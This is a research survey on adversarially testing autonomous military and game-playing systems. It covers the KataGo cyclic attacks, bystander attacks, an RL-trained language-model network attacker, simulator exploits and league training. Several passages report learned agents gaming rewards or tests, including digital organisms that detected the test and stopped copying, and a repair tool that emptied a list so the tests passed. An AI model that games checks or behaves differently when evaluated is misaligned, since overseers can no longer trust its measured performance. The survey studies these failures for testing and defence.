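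| Defended program | Attacker | Program's visits per move | Attacker's wins | Attacker's training cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | New, non-cyclic | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Cyclic | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Cyclic | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of iterated training | Ninth-round attacker | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of iterated training | Fresh attacker | 512 | 81% | 5% |
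| Vision transformer | Cyclic | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

The non-cyclic attacker in the first row found an unrelated error. KataGo needlessly gave away two stones, and a rule against repeating an earlier board position then stopped it from taking a stone back. KataGo had trained with this rule, and its network's input marked the moves the rule forbade.

Iterated training is closest to what a careful developer of a military system might do. In each round, the defender played 18% of its games against a frozen copy of the latest attacker and the rest against itself. When its win rate stopped rising, the researchers froze the defender and trained the attacker against it. With some search, each new defender usually beat all the attackers it had already met. But each attacker could generally find another form of the cyclic attack, with a loop of a different size or different stones inside it. People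 see little difference between these variations and defend against all of them in the same way, whereas the program seems to have learned them one at a time.

Tseng and colleagues then trained a new attacker that had never played against the intermediate defenders. It started from an early version of the original attacker that had not yet learned the cyclic attack, and it still learned a cyclic attack. A developer who had tested the final defender only against the nine attackers it had trained on would have thought the problem nearly solved, which is why it matters so much to test against opponents held back from training.

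The defences helped somewhat. The fresh attacker's win rate fell from 81% at 512 visits to 4% at 4,096, and the attacker stopped improving. Tseng and colleagues also found that stopping any fixed attack took little computing compared with finding it. Over the nine rounds, the search for attacks used 18 times as much computing as the defence. The defences also reduced ordinary playing strength to some extent, since the undefended KataGo beat the final defender in 66% of games at 4,096 visits.

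The table's high compute figure for the vision transformer is a little misleading, because its attacker inherited most of its training from the original KataGo attacker. The extra training took less compute than training the program it beat. The transformer's defeat suggests that the vulnerability does not come from using convolutional networks. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play, because a program that plays only itself may never need to learn what happens to large loops. They also cite parallel work in which a hybrid of the two network types held up better against cyclic positions but remained vulnerable. The newest KataGo network they attacked dates from May 2024, so their figures may not hold for later versions.

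Gleave and colleagues had seen a milder version of the same pattern with the robots. After the runner practised against the fallen blocker, that blocker's win rate dropped from 87% to about 10%. A newly trained blocker then won at least as often as the first had, but it had to lie where the runner would trip over it. The practice had apparently stopped the purely visual attack and forced red to do something closer to actual blocking. In Go, by contrast, the new attacks were still mostly cyclic.

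### An enemy without a copy

One objection is that an enemy without a copy of the system gets far less practice than the cyclic attacker did. The attacker played about a million games in training and could query KataGo's network about any position.

The evidence on transfer partly supports this reply. Wang and colleagues tested the cyclic attacker, without further training, against two other superhuman programs. It won 8 of 132 games (6%) against Leela Zero and 5 of 142 (4%) against ELF OpenGo. Even 6% is remarkable for a player of beginner's strength, but it is probably too low for an army to rely on. Attackers also specialise in one version of their victim. When Wang and colleagues retrained theirs against the newer KataGo, its win rate against the older one fell from 97% to 56%.

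The idea behind the attack transferred far better than the trained network did. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the research team, studied records of the attacker's games and then played without computer help. Pelrine won 14 of 15 games against the strongest bot on a public Go server, a version of KataGo that the team did not run. Pelrine also won after giving that bot nine extra stones at the start, a lead that a human professional would almost never lose with against anyone. Pelrine beat KataGo and Leela Zero at 100,000 visits each as well. Other players have since used cyclic attacks against several more programs, including FineArt, which is not open to inspection.

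So an attacker needed a copy of the program to find the weakness but not to use it. A person could learn the attack because it is a general plan: build a bait group, let the program surround it, surround the program's stones in turn and hold enough of the board elsewhere. An attack that needs exact joint angles, like the fallen blocker's, would presumably be much harder for a person to reuse.

This carries over only partly to weapons. The Go programs that lost all learned in much the same way, so they may share a weakness that independently designed military systems would not. Pelrine could also play public bots freely, and both players in Go see the whole board. An enemy would need either a similar system to practise on or a long chance to watch the real one. This is more plausible for a cheap drone that thousands of units use and an enemy regularly captures than for a new fighter.

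KataGo's history also shows how long a weakness can go unnoticed. The program had been public since 2019, and many enthusiasts and professionals had played against it and used it to analyse games. Wang and colleagues know of nobody who had exploited either weakness before they did. Yet several human players learned the cyclic attack soon after a machine found it. An enemy who ran a similar search, or obtained the test records, might also learn to exploit a weakness quickly.

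An adversarial policy is a poor model of an enemy. A beginner-level policy's 97% win rate against KataGo is almost no help in estimating how often KataGo would lose to its usual opponents. The useful results of such a test are the error, how hard it was to find, and whether a person can reproduce it. Testers could give the game records to a human red team, as happened informally with Pelrine, and first fix the errors the team can reproduce. The remaining errors still matter because an enemy can use software too.

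### Bystanders and network attackers

The experiments described so far had two sides, but a military system also shares roads, airspace and sea lanes with neutral parties. Peng, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained bystanders that take no part in the victims' task but can affect it by moving and acting nearby. In four scenarios from the strategy game StarCraft II, the bystanders reduced the victims' win rates by 87% to 96%. In a driving simulator, they reduced success by 80% on a motorway and 40% at an intersection. The attack was more effective with more bystanders and on harder tasks, and the team reports that existing defences did not stop it in a few experiments.

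A test with only red and blue forces would miss this kind of failure. Still, the bystanders had trained specifically to make the victims fail, so the figures don't predict how a system would cope with ordinary civilian traffic. They are more relevant to an enemy who controls vehicles that appear neutral.

Autonomous cyber defence is closer to military use than Go is, and researchers there have mostly tested defenders against fixed, hand-written attackers. *Trident* (Masukawa, Bryant et al., 2026) used reinforcement learning to train a language model to plan attacks on simulated networks guarded by learned defenders. Against this model rather than the usual hand-written attacker, four defenders in one simulator scored 628% worse on average, and a defender in another simulator lost more than 99% of its reward. (Scores can be negative, so they can fall by more than 100%.) The trained model had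 7 billion parameters but outperformed much larger general-purpose models, possibly because practice against the actual defenders mattered more than general ability.

It is less clear that this attacker won without fighting well. Masukawa and colleagues report that it learned to avoid decoys and to change its priorities with the situation, as a competent human intruder would. Some of the damage may therefore reflect how undemanding the hand-written attacker had been, rather than a peculiar blind spot in the defenders. Matches against a simple scripted defender would help separate the two explanations, as the games against novices did for KataGo. Masukawa and colleagues also barred their attacker from reading hidden simulator data, such as which machines were decoys. This prevented one easy kind of meaningless win, though all of the attacker's victories were over simulated networks.

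## When does an opponent beat the simulator instead of the system?

An opponent can also win through an error in the simulator. A simulator artifact is a feature of a simulation, its rules or its scoring that has no real-world counterpart, such as the hidden data that Masukawa and colleagues kept from their attacker. The cyclic attack exposed a fault in KataGo itself, but a red force that exploits an artifact can beat a blue force that has no fault, and testers then learn only about the simulator.

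Researchers have found artifacts in physics, in sensor and damage models, in the information agents receive, in their speed and precision, and in scoring. Many of the best cases come from *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018), which collects 32 first-hand accounts of surprises from people who evolve programs and virtual creatures.

### Where artifacts come from

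A simulator approximates movement by calculating it in short time steps. When Karl Sims evolved swimming creatures for a project published in 1994, he used a simple method that worked for ordinary motion but accumulated errors at high speed. Some creatures evolved to twitch small body parts very quickly, and the errors drove them through the water at unrealistic speeds.

In the case closest to military testing, in 1997, Robert Feldt evolved software to brake aircraft landing on a carrier. Nearly perfect solutions appeared almost at once, even for heavy bombers. The software applied a force so large that the number did not fit in memory and rolled over to zero, so the simulator recorded no stress on the aircraft or the pilot and gave a perfect score.

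Other physical artifacts come from rules that designers chose for convenience. Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019), in *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, trained two teams to play hide-and-seek among movable boxes and ramps. The hiders learned to build shelters, the seekers learned to climb in using ramps, and the hiders then learned to lock the ramps far away. After 380 million games, the seekers had learned to climb from a locked ramp onto a box, hold on to it and ride it to the shelter, which surprised the researchers. This "box surfing" worked because agents could push themselves along without touching the ground, and a box they were holding moved with them. Packt Hub, a technology site, reports that seekers also learned to launch themselves upwards by running at a wall with a ramp at the right angle.

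The hiders responded to box surfing by locking every box before they built a shelter, and teams of one or two often ran out of time. They spent that time defending against an attack that would be impossible outside the simulator. If engineers trained a blue force against a red force that exploited the simulator in this way, blue could also waste effort on a threat that does not exist.

*Sim2Real Predictivity* (Kadian, Truong et al., 2019) describes a similar shortcut in Habitat, a simulator for indoor robots. When a simulated robot hit a wall, it slid along it. Game software often works this way because sliding makes control smoother for people. Agents learned to take shorter paths by sliding, but the real robot stopped when it touched a wall.

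Sensor models can also be incomplete. *Developing AI Agents with Simulated Data* (2026) lists noise, changing light and sensor delay among the factors that simulators may ignore. In the Habitat simulator, agents knew their position exactly. The real robot's own sensors gave its position with an error of about 40 cm, but it had to stop within 20 cm of its goal to succeed. Kadian and colleagues had to add a laser scanner, which cut the error to about 7 cm.

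Errors in a damage model can reward absurd tactics. In the Atari game Q*bert, an evolved player lured an enemy into jumping off the platform with it. The player scored points for the kill, the game did not deduct a life, and the player could repeat the trick until time ran out. A wargame that did not penalize red for losing drones would similarly encourage suicide attacks.

Agents can also exploit information that a real enemy would not have, often because researchers supplied it by accident. In one experiment that Lehman and colleagues describe, simulated animals had to learn which objects were food and which were poison. Food and poison always alternated, so the best networks ignored the objects almost entirely. In another, Charles Ofria tested each mutant digital organism in isolation to remove any that copied itself faster than its parent. The organisms evolved to recognise the test's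 unchanging inputs and stop copying during the test. A red force could similarly learn that blue's reinforcements always arrive in the same minute.

Clear cases in which reaction speed alone produced a false win are harder to find, although many simulated agents react instantly. The nearest measurements are in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022), in which Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt trained agents on rewards that differed slightly from what the designers wanted. In a traffic simulation, finer control of acceleration left the score on the flawed reward about the same but worsened results on the intended one. In an epidemic simulation, better information about infections had a similar, smaller effect. Neither experiment varied reaction time.

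Opponents also commonly exploit scoring and end-of-game rules, as the Go attacker did when it got KataGo to pass too early. A program-repair tool, asked to fix a faulty sorting program, made it return an empty list, which passed because the tests only checked that nothing was out of order. In a five-in-a-row tournament on an infinite board, an evolved player won many games by choosing a very distant square. Its opponents tried to expand their stored copy of the board to include that square, ran out of memory and crashed, which forfeited the game.

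Wargames often give one side time to set up, and this can create an artifact too. Baker and colleagues tried a version of hide-and-seek in which the hiders guarded food and the seekers could not move for the first half of the game. The hiders learned to push the frozen seekers into a corner and wall them in, though the researchers had expected them to build a large fort around the food.

Public examples from military simulators are scarce, though developers have connected learning agents to several. *Reinforcement learning for autonomous and novel behavior in OneSAF* (Kelly, Pevey and Roach, 2025) presents learning agents in a US Army simulation as a way to generate strategies "with minimal human bias". Less human guidance also leaves more room for exploits that no soldier would consider. Abmarl's *AI-Enabled Conflict Simulation* describes an agent that learned to reach a waypoint in JCATS,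 a simulation from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, but that task is too simple to reveal much. Lehman and colleagues say that researchers usually treat the bugs that agents exploit as a nuisance, fix them and publish nothing. Military developers probably do the same, and secrecy gives them another reason not to publish.

### Why stronger search makes the problem worse

Suppose a search tries 10,000 tactics that are all equally good. The simulator scores each one with an independent error, drawn from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation *s*. An error larger than 3.7*s* has a chance of about one in 10,000, so about one tactic should get an error that large. On average, the highest score overstates the tactic's true performance by about 3.9*s*. If *s* is 5 percentage points of win rate, the top-scoring tactic appears about 19 points better than it is, even though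 it is no better than the others.

The overestimate grows slowly with more search, from about 2.5*s* for 100 tactics to 4.9*s* for a million. Search still finds better tactics when their true quality differs. If true quality varies as widely as the error, the best of 10,000 tactics appears about 5.4*s* above average, and half of that advantage is real.

Testers can easily remove errors caused by luck in the simulated battles by replaying the winning tactic with new random numbers. But an error built into the simulator returns in every replay. Such errors also need not be normally distributed. Feldt's overflow made a terrible solution score as perfect, and a single tactic that exploits an error like that will outscore every legitimate tactic in the search. A strong search will probably find such a tactic, even if a weak one never would.

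Pan and colleagues observed something like this with nine flawed rewards. In five cases, more capable agents did worse by the intended measure, and in four of those the decline was sudden. In one traffic simulation, the designers wanted short journeys but rewarded high average speed. Small neural networks learned to merge a car onto a motorway, but larger ones learned to stop it on the slip road, which kept the motorway traffic fast and left the car's passengers stuck. In most of the nine cases, the flawed and intended rewards were strongly correlated, so the designers would not have found the problem by checking that the two agreed on ordinary behaviour. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) also found that, across a wide range of simulated environments, optimising a flawed reward eventually reduces performance on the intended one with high probability.

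The search may also become much faster. *AgentGarten* (2026) returned to hide-and-seek with one hider and one seeker, both run by a pretrained model that could reason about earlier games and revise its play. These agents quickly reached tool-use strategies like those of 2019 without learning from scratch. Agents like these will probably also need less practice to find simulator artifacts.

### Checking a suspicious win

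The easiest check is to rerun the attack many times with slightly different simulator settings, such as the time step or the method of calculating motion. These settings exist only in the software, so a real tactic should not depend on them. If halving the time step makes an attack fail, as it probably would have for Sims's twitching swimmers, the attack almost certainly relied on a numerical error. Testers should compare win rates over many runs, since Pope and colleagues found that rounding differences alone could reverse the result of a single dogfight.

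The effects of changing mass, wind or starting positions are harder to interpret, because a real tactic may depend on them. An ambush that works only at one distance is fragile, but a careful enemy could arrange that distance. The trained red force may also have learned one version of the tactic too exactly, so testers should retrain it briefly under the new conditions before they dismiss the attack. An attack can also work under every such change and still be impossible in the real world. Box surfing would presumably have worked with boxes of many sizes, because agents could push themselves through the air on any of them.

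Replaying the attack in a simulator written by other people can expose errors of that kind. Strand and colleagues designed their air-combat system, LEAD, so that users can train behaviour in one simulator and run it in another with a different level of detail. If the attack fails in the second simulator, testers have to work out which simulator is wrong, and if it succeeds, the two may share a mistake. Kadian and colleagues list several other simulators in which robots slide along walls, so the corner-cutting trick might have passed this check.

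Testers also need evidence that the second simulator predicts real results. Kadian and colleagues tested nine navigation agents in Habitat and on a real robot, in matching rooms. The correlation between success in simulation and in reality was only 0.18, partly because nearly every agent succeeded almost all the time in simulation. When the researchers turned off sliding, the correlation rose to 0.844. They had chosen the new setting from 22 combinations using the same nine agents, so selection may explain some of the improvement.

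Results from other robots vary just as widely. *What do we learn from a large-scale study of pre-trained visual representations* (2023) reports a correlation of −0.475 for one set of simulated tasks, so systems that did better in simulation tended to do worse in reality. The correlation was 0.895 for simulations designed to match the real experiments. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026), which tested models that control robots from images and instructions, attributes differences between simulators mainly to their realism. Swapping the object the robot handled changed the models' scores but not their ranking. A more detailed simulator is therefore a sensible choice for the replay, provided someone has compared it with real trials.

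Asking a person to reproduce the attack tests whether it depends on superhuman speed or leaked data. It doesn't if the person can carry it out with ordinary controls and only the information a real commander would have. But a person in the same simulator can exploit the same faulty physics. For example, a human player could presumably learn to surf on a box. If the person fails, the attack may still be realistic, because a real enemy might also use software.

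An expert can sometimes reject a result without playing. In one case from Lehman and colleagues, a search for underground rock layers produced a chaotic pile of shapes that scored extremely well, but a specialist immediately dismissed it. However, strangeness alone is a poor reason to reject a tactic. Richard Watson and Sevan Ficici evolved real two-wheeled robots to drive towards a light, and many of them spun their way there. Spinning looked inefficient, but it worked at higher speeds than the textbook solution and coped better with differences between individual robots.

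Hardware tests give the strongest evidence about physics, but they are slow. The 405 real runs in the navigation study took 40.5 hours, while the simulated ones took less than a minute. Military trials are even more expensive, and safety rules may forbid the manoeuvre that needs testing, as they did with close head-on passes in the X-62A flights. Small samples also leave a lot of doubt, since an attack that fails in all ten of its trials could still have a true success rate as high as about 26% (at 95% confidence, assuming independent trials).

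Success on one machine can also mislead. Adrian Thompson evolved a circuit on a real chip that told two signals apart perfectly, but it worked only at the temperature of his laboratory and relied on quirks of that particular chip. Testers should therefore try an attack on several units and in different conditions. Even then, they will have confirmed only that the equipment can perform the attack, not that the attack would succeed against an enemy's target.

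When an attack fails these checks, the simulator's developers can still use it as a bug report. After Sims corrected his simulator, his creatures evolved many realistic ways to move. One repair isn't always enough, though. When physicists asked William Punch to find low-energy arrangements of carbon, the first solution put all the atoms at a single point. The physicists corrected their model, and the next solution broke a different physical law.

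### Randomising the simulator

Domain randomisation, which Lockheed used for its missile-evading agents, varies settings such as mass, friction and delay so that an agent can't rely on the errors of one simulator. Muratore, Gienger and Peters (2019), in *Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning*, explain why this helps. Let J(θ, ξ) be the score of policy θ in a simulator with settings ξ. Training on *n* randomly chosen versions means choosing the policy with the highest average score:

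Ĵₙ(θ) = (1/n) · Σᵢ J(θ, ξᵢ)

The average overestimate, which they call the simulation optimisation bias, is

E[max_θ Ĵₙ(θ)] − max_θ E[J(θ, ξ)] ≥ 0

The first term is the score that the best-looking policy gets on the sample, averaged over all possible samples. The second is the true score of the best policy. The difference can't be negative, because on any sample the best-looking policy scores at least as well as the best policy. The difference tends to shrink as *n* grows. In the example of 10,000 tactics, if errors were independent across versions of the simulator, averaging over 100 versions would cut the standard deviation to a tenth and the overestimate from 3.9*s* to 0.39*s*.

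Muratore and colleagues turned this into a rule for stopping training once an estimate of the remaining bias is small enough. Without further training, their policies balanced a ball on a plate and a pole on a cart on real equipment, though these tasks are much simpler than combat. The argument also assumes that the real world resembles a draw from the range of simulators used in training. *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer* (2021) gives stronger guarantees about how close to optimal such a policy will be, but only if the set of simulators is finite or varies smoothly. Neither result protects against an error that all the simulators share.

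Someone also has to choose how much to vary each setting. *How to pick the domain randomization parameters for sim-to-real transfer* (2019) treats this as an outer optimisation problem around policy training, and adjusts the ranges until the trained policy does well on the real system. *Data-efficient Domain Randomization with Bayesian Optimization* (2020) also uses real results to adjust them. Military testers could do this for their own drones, but they can rarely experiment with an enemy's missile.

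Random variation in training can lead an opponent to learn more strategies. When Baker and colleagues varied the number of players, the boxes, the walls and the starting positions, hide-and-seek agents went through six stages of strategy, compared with two when there were no walls and everything else was fixed. But one of the six was box surfing, which was still possible because the researchers had not changed the faulty movement rule that allowed it.

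The main drawback of randomisation is that it favours tactics that work in almost all conditions. For example, if one simulated battle in ten is foggy, a drone attack that always succeeds in fog and never in other weather will succeed 10% of the time on average. Training would instead select a mediocre attack that succeeds 30% of the time in any weather, even though a real enemy could simply wait for fog. Testers can reduce this problem by letting the simulated opponent observe or choose any condition that a real enemy could, and randomising only the rest.

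Noise that helps in training can make a test less accurate. In Kadian and colleagues' study, agents trained with full movement noise did better on the real robot than matching agents trained with half as much. But simulated tests predicted the real results best without noise, which suggests that the noise model was wrong. However, the best agent that worked directly from colour images, without measuring or estimating depth, had trained without noise and with sliding allowed.

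### Limiting speed and information

Testers can also give red a reaction delay, limit how often it moves its controls, and show it only what its sensors could detect. This needn't make red much weaker. In the traffic experiment by Pan and colleagues, coarser control barely changed the score the agents were trying to maximise and improved the result the designers wanted. Falco won the AlphaDogfight Trials while adjusting its controls less often than many of its rivals.

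Restricting information during training takes more computing. In hide-and-seek, each agent acted only on what it could see, but a separate network that evaluated its progress during training received the full state of the game. When that network received only what the agent could see, agents trained with the same computing budget never got past using ramps. It therefore seems better to give the training software information about the whole battlefield and restrict only what red can use when it acts.

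Limiting the simulated opponent to human abilities would rule out real tactics if the enemy also has autonomous weapons. A swarm of networked drones may react faster than any pilot and share more information than a single crew could take in. The limits should come from estimates of the enemy's equipment, including its sensors, data links and processors. Because those estimates may be wrong, testers should repeat the test with looser limits. If an attack works only with a reaction time of 20 milliseconds, they can ask whether the enemy has, or could soon build, a machine that fast.

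## How can training produce many different opponents?

A red force can stay within the limits of the enemy's equipment and still attack in only one way. If blue beats it, testers learn only how blue handles that tactic. Training several opponents separately may not help, because they may all settle on the same easy tactic. Researchers have therefore developed methods that train a population of opponents and push its members towards different strategies.

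### Why self-play can go in circles

Suppose an agent learns rock-paper-scissors by self-play, and its first version always plays rock. The second version learns to play paper, the third scissors, and the fourth rock again. Each version always beats the one before it, so a graph of those results would look like steady progress. But if a win is worth 1 point and a loss −1, every version has an exploitability of 1, the worst possible. DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019), about a program that plays the strategy game StarCraft II, attributes such cycles to forgetting, in which the agent keeps improving against its current self but loses the ability to beat older versions.

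Fictitious play deals with this by training each new version against an even mix of all earlier ones. The best reply to rock is paper, and the best reply to an even mix of rock and paper is paper again. Against one rock and two papers, scissors and paper both average 1/3 of a point, so the next version can play scissors. In the long run each move makes up about a third of the series, which is the equilibrium. The mix reaches equilibrium in every two-player zero-sum game, but the newest version may still play a single move. Testers who want the equilibrium opponent therefore have to keep the old versions and draw from them at random.

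### Policy-space response oracles

Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, turned this idea into a more general method, policy-space response oracles (PSRO). An oracle here is a training run that returns an approximate best response. The method works as follows:

1. Give each side one policy, such as acting at random.
2. Play every red policy against every blue policy and record the average scores in a table.
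3. Use the table to choose a mix of existing policies for each side.
4. Train a new red policy against blue's mix, drawing one frozen blue policy from it for each episode. Train a new blue policy against red's mix in the same way.
5. Add the new policies to the table and return to step 2.

If blue's mix plays policy β_k with probability σ_k, and u is red's average score, step 4 looks for

π_new = argmax_π Σ_k σ_k · u(π, β_k)

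The method's behaviour depends on how step 3 chooses σ. Putting all the probability on the newest policy gives the cycle described above, and spreading it evenly gives fictitious play. Using the equilibrium of the table gives an older method called double oracle. In rock-paper-scissors, double oracle starts with rock and adds paper. The equilibrium between those two is always to play paper, so it then adds scissors, the best response to paper. With all three moves in the table, the equilibrium plays each a third of the time, and no new policy can gain anything against it.

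Double oracle had to add every move in the game before it could stop, which would be impractical in a battle with countless possible tactics. Lanctot and colleagues point to evidence that many games need far fewer moves. They also warn that policies trained only against an equilibrium mix may perform poorly in situations that equilibrium play never reaches. They therefore gave every policy in the mix a minimum probability.

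Their experiments show how much agents can depend on their training partners. In a simple laser-tag game, they trained pairs of agents in separate runs and then swapped partners between runs. Depending on the map, the pair's combined score fell by 34% to 72%, although every run had used the same method. With a parallel version of PSRO, it fell by only 5% to 15%.

In Leduc poker, a method based on fictitious play eventually reached lower exploitability than PSRO, but PSRO won more from fixed, flawed opponents. The ability to exploit mistakes is arguably more useful than low exploitability for finding faults in a frozen system.

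### The AlphaStar league

A league is a population of agents that train against one another in different roles. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, 2019) describes the best-known example, the league that trained AlphaStar. StarCraft II players choose one of three races, build an economy and an army, and see only the parts of the map near their own units. For each race, the league had one main agent, one main exploiter and two league exploiters. All twelve agents started as imitations of human players and trained for 44 days, producing almost 900 frozen copies, called players.

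| Role | Opponents in training | When the league saves a copy | Reset to the starting policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main agent | 35% current main agents, 50% all past players, 15% past main agents it can no longer beat and past main exploiters | Every 2 billion steps | Never |
| Main exploiter | Current main agents, or their older versions if it is losing badly | After beating all three main agents in over 70% of games, or after 4 billion steps | Always |
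| League exploiter | All past players | After beating every player in over 70% of games, or after 2 billion steps | 25% of the time |

Only the main agents have to be good all-round players. A main exploiter looks for weaknesses in the current main agents, while a league exploiter looks for a strategy that no player in the league can beat. Neither exploiter has to withstand counterattacks. Resets make exploiters restart their search, so they are less likely to keep refining the same strategy. For a weapons test, the exploiters may be more useful than the main agents because their only purpose is to find failures.

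The league also needs a rule for choosing among hundreds of past players. An even mix wastes most games on opponents that the agent already beats. Vinyals and colleagues instead used prioritised fictitious self-play. If x_B is the agent's win rate against player B, the probability of playing B next is

P(B) = f(x_B) / Σ_C f(x_C), with f(x) = (1 − x)^p

A larger *p* concentrates more games on the hardest opponents. DI-engine, an open-source toolkit that reimplements the league, uses *p* = 2. For three opponents that the agent beats 90%, 50% and 10% of the time, the weights are 0.01, 0.25 and 0.81. Dividing each weight by their total, 1.07, gives the shares in the third column below. The last column shows an alternative, x(1 − x), which favours evenly matched opponents. Vinyals and colleagues used it for main exploiters and for main agents that were struggling.

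| Agent's win rate | Even mix | (1 − x)² | x(1 − x) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 33% | 1% | 21% |
| 0.5 | 33% | 23% | 58% |
| 0.1 | 33% | 76% | 21% |

The rule matters most when one rare opponent exploits a real weakness. Suppose an agent beats 99 past players 95% of the time and always loses to one other. Under an even mix, it meets that player in only 1% of games, so those losses have little effect on training. If each opponent is weighted by the square of the agent's loss rate against it, that player's share rises to 1 / (1 + 99 × 0.0025), or about 80%. According to *An Empirical Study on Google Research Football Multi-agent Scenarios* (2023), a main agent therefore has to beat everyone in the population, whereas in PSRO it has to beat only a mix chosen by game theory.

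### Did the league work?

Vinyals and colleagues tested parts of the design in smaller experiments, on one map and with one race. Main agents alone reached an Elo rating of 1,540 (a higher rating means a stronger player). Adding main exploiters raised this to 1,693, and adding league exploiters raised it to 1,824. The experiments also showed that an agent can have a high rating and still lose often to its own past versions. Plain self-play reached 1,519, close to the 1,540 for a mixture of self-play and prioritised opponents, but its lowest win rate against its past versions averaged only 46%, compared with 71% for the mixture.

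AlphaStar's final agents reached Grandmaster level with all three races on the public game server and ranked above 99.8% of active players. They won 61 of 90 games in the last round. AlphaStar played under anonymous accounts, so its opponents could not study it. Vinyals and colleagues say the games do not directly measure how it would cope with repeated attempts to exploit it.

Later researchers found such a weakness. *A Robust and Opponent-Aware League Training Method for StarCraft II* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2023) cites published games in which Grandmaster players easily beat AlphaStar with unusual attacks. One was the cannon rush, in which a player secretly builds gun turrets beside the enemy's base early in the game. AlphaStar rarely scouted, so it often lacked information about what its opponent was doing.

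The two teams also disagree about why exploiters stop winning. The main exploiters' results worsened during AlphaStar's training, which Vinyals and colleagues took as a sign that the main agents were becoming harder to exploit. Huang and colleagues saw a similar decline when they rebuilt the league, but concluded that the exploiters were losing the ability to find weaknesses. The cannon rush partly supports the second reading because it shows that weaknesses remained. As with the approximate best responses of Timbers and colleagues, a failed search gives only a lower bound on exploitability.

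Huang and colleagues gave some exploiters a particular strategy to pursue. Some refined the main agent's most successful strategies, while others practised ones that it carried out poorly. The team also trained its agents to predict what the opponent was building and rewarded useful scouting. The resulting agent used far less computing than AlphaStar and won 35 of 65 games against four professionals. Three of them played 20 games each, which gave them time to look for weaknesses. The games were too few to rule out that the agent and the professionals were evenly matched, and all of them used a single race.

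Training time and data needs are still obstacles. *TStarBot-X* (2020), which used a smaller version of the league, found that a single training period for the exploiters would have taken more than 10 days at AlphaStar's settings. *Minimax Exploiter* (2023) proposes an exploiter that learns from less data. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares training methods in a fighting game. League training and PSRO both clearly beat agents that simply learned side by side, but the league used about 700 million steps and PSRO about 250 million. *Code-Space Response Oracles* (2026) develops PSRO further by using language models to write policies as code, which should make it easier for testers to see what each opponent does.

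### Population-based training and the measurement of variety

Population-based training is a related method in which many agents learn at once. Every so often, the software replaces weak agents with copies of strong ones and slightly changes the copies' training settings, such as how fast they learn or how much reward they get for intermediate goals. Vinyals and colleagues cite agents that trained this way, with rewards that evolved during training, and reached human level in a capture-the-flag video game. The method is good at finding settings that work, but copying strong agents tends to make the population more alike, so even a large population may lack variety.

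Behavioural diversity measures how differently agents act, for example by comparing their routes or the units they build. Response diversity measures how differently they perform against a range of opponents. An invented example shows why both matter, using red's win rates for four drone attacks against three defences.

| Red policy | Defence A | Defence B | Defence C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low attack from the north | 80% | 30% | 40% |
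| Low attack from the north, weaving | 80% | 30% | 40% |
| Decoys first, then a high attack | 20% | 70% | 40% |
| Half-strength attacks from two sides | 45% | 45% | 35% |

The first two attacks look different but do equally well against every defence, so weaving doesn't affect the results here. The two-sided attack has its own pattern of results, but red would do better against all three defences by choosing at random between the northern attack and the decoys, which gives 50%, 50% and 40%. But this test depends on which defences are in the table. Weaving might matter a lot against a fourth defence whose sensors lose track of turning targets. Testers should be slow to discard an attack just because it adds nothing against the systems they have.

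Vinyals and colleagues measured both kinds of diversity in AlphaStar. The exploiters showed variety in behaviour by quickly trying many combinations of units. The team also counted rock-paper-scissors cycles, in which each agent beat the next at least 70% of the time. About 3 million cycles included at least one exploiter, but only about 200 involved main agents alone. The exploiters clearly had different strengths, whereas newer main agents mostly beat older ones.

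The team compared whole leagues using relative population performance, which is the expected result when each league's equilibrium mix of agents plays the other's. A league's score can rise when it gains an agent that beats the other league's mix, but not when it gains a copy of an agent it already has. The score rose from 6% for main agents alone to 35% with main exploiters and 62% with both kinds of exploiter. This measures how useful the variety is against other machines, and human tactics may differ from all of them.

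Training opponents by different methods is one practical way to get variety. In *Superhuman Safe and Agile Racing through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a racing agent raced against its own past versions 75% of the time and a fixed group of other agents the rest of the time. Some agents in that group had learned by racing alone and took aggressive risks. The agent would not have faced such risks in self-play, because its past versions drove much as it did.

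### Leagues in air combat

Military researchers have adopted parts of these methods, though often without AlphaStar's exploiters. Heron Systems' league of 102 agents for the AlphaDogfight Trials was an early example. In *Coordinated Strategies in Realistic Air Combat by Hierarchical Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025), simulated F-16s and A-4s first fight simple enemies, then themselves, and finally policies chosen at random from those that self-play produced. This last stage, which the researchers call league-play, exposes an agent to several styles of flying but doesn't search specifically for its weaknesses.

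*Evolutionary Enhanced Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative Air Combat* (2026) trains teams that fight beyond visual range. Its pool of opponents starts with a rule-based expert from the researchers' laboratory. At set intervals, the software creates variants of the learning agent and tests them against an opponent from the pool.

Drone researchers also use prioritised self-play, but they apply the name to opposite rules for choosing opponents. *Intercepting an Agile Target with Net-Carrying Drones using Competitive Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes it as favouring harder opponents, as in AlphaStar. In *AgilePE* (2026), which trains drones to chase and evade each other, each side mostly meets past opponents that it usually beats. This avoids wasting time on hopeless matches, but the agent will rarely practise against a tactic that defeats it. Testers should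 therefore ask a supplier for the formula used to weight opponents, because they can't tell from the name what the red force trained against.

The simulation environment also limits what a league can learn. *BVR Sim* (Sun and Tan, 2026) compares its open air-combat simulator with three others, BVR Gym, LAG and B-ACE. All four allow rule-based opponents and self-play. But BVR Gym fires missiles automatically, so a red pilot can't learn when to hold fire. BVR Sim lets the agent decide when to fire, but by default the software chooses the target and weapon. BVR Sim's models of electronic warfare, terrain, weather and countermeasures are also incomplete, and adding agents to a league won't produce jamming tactics if the simulator doesn't model jamming.

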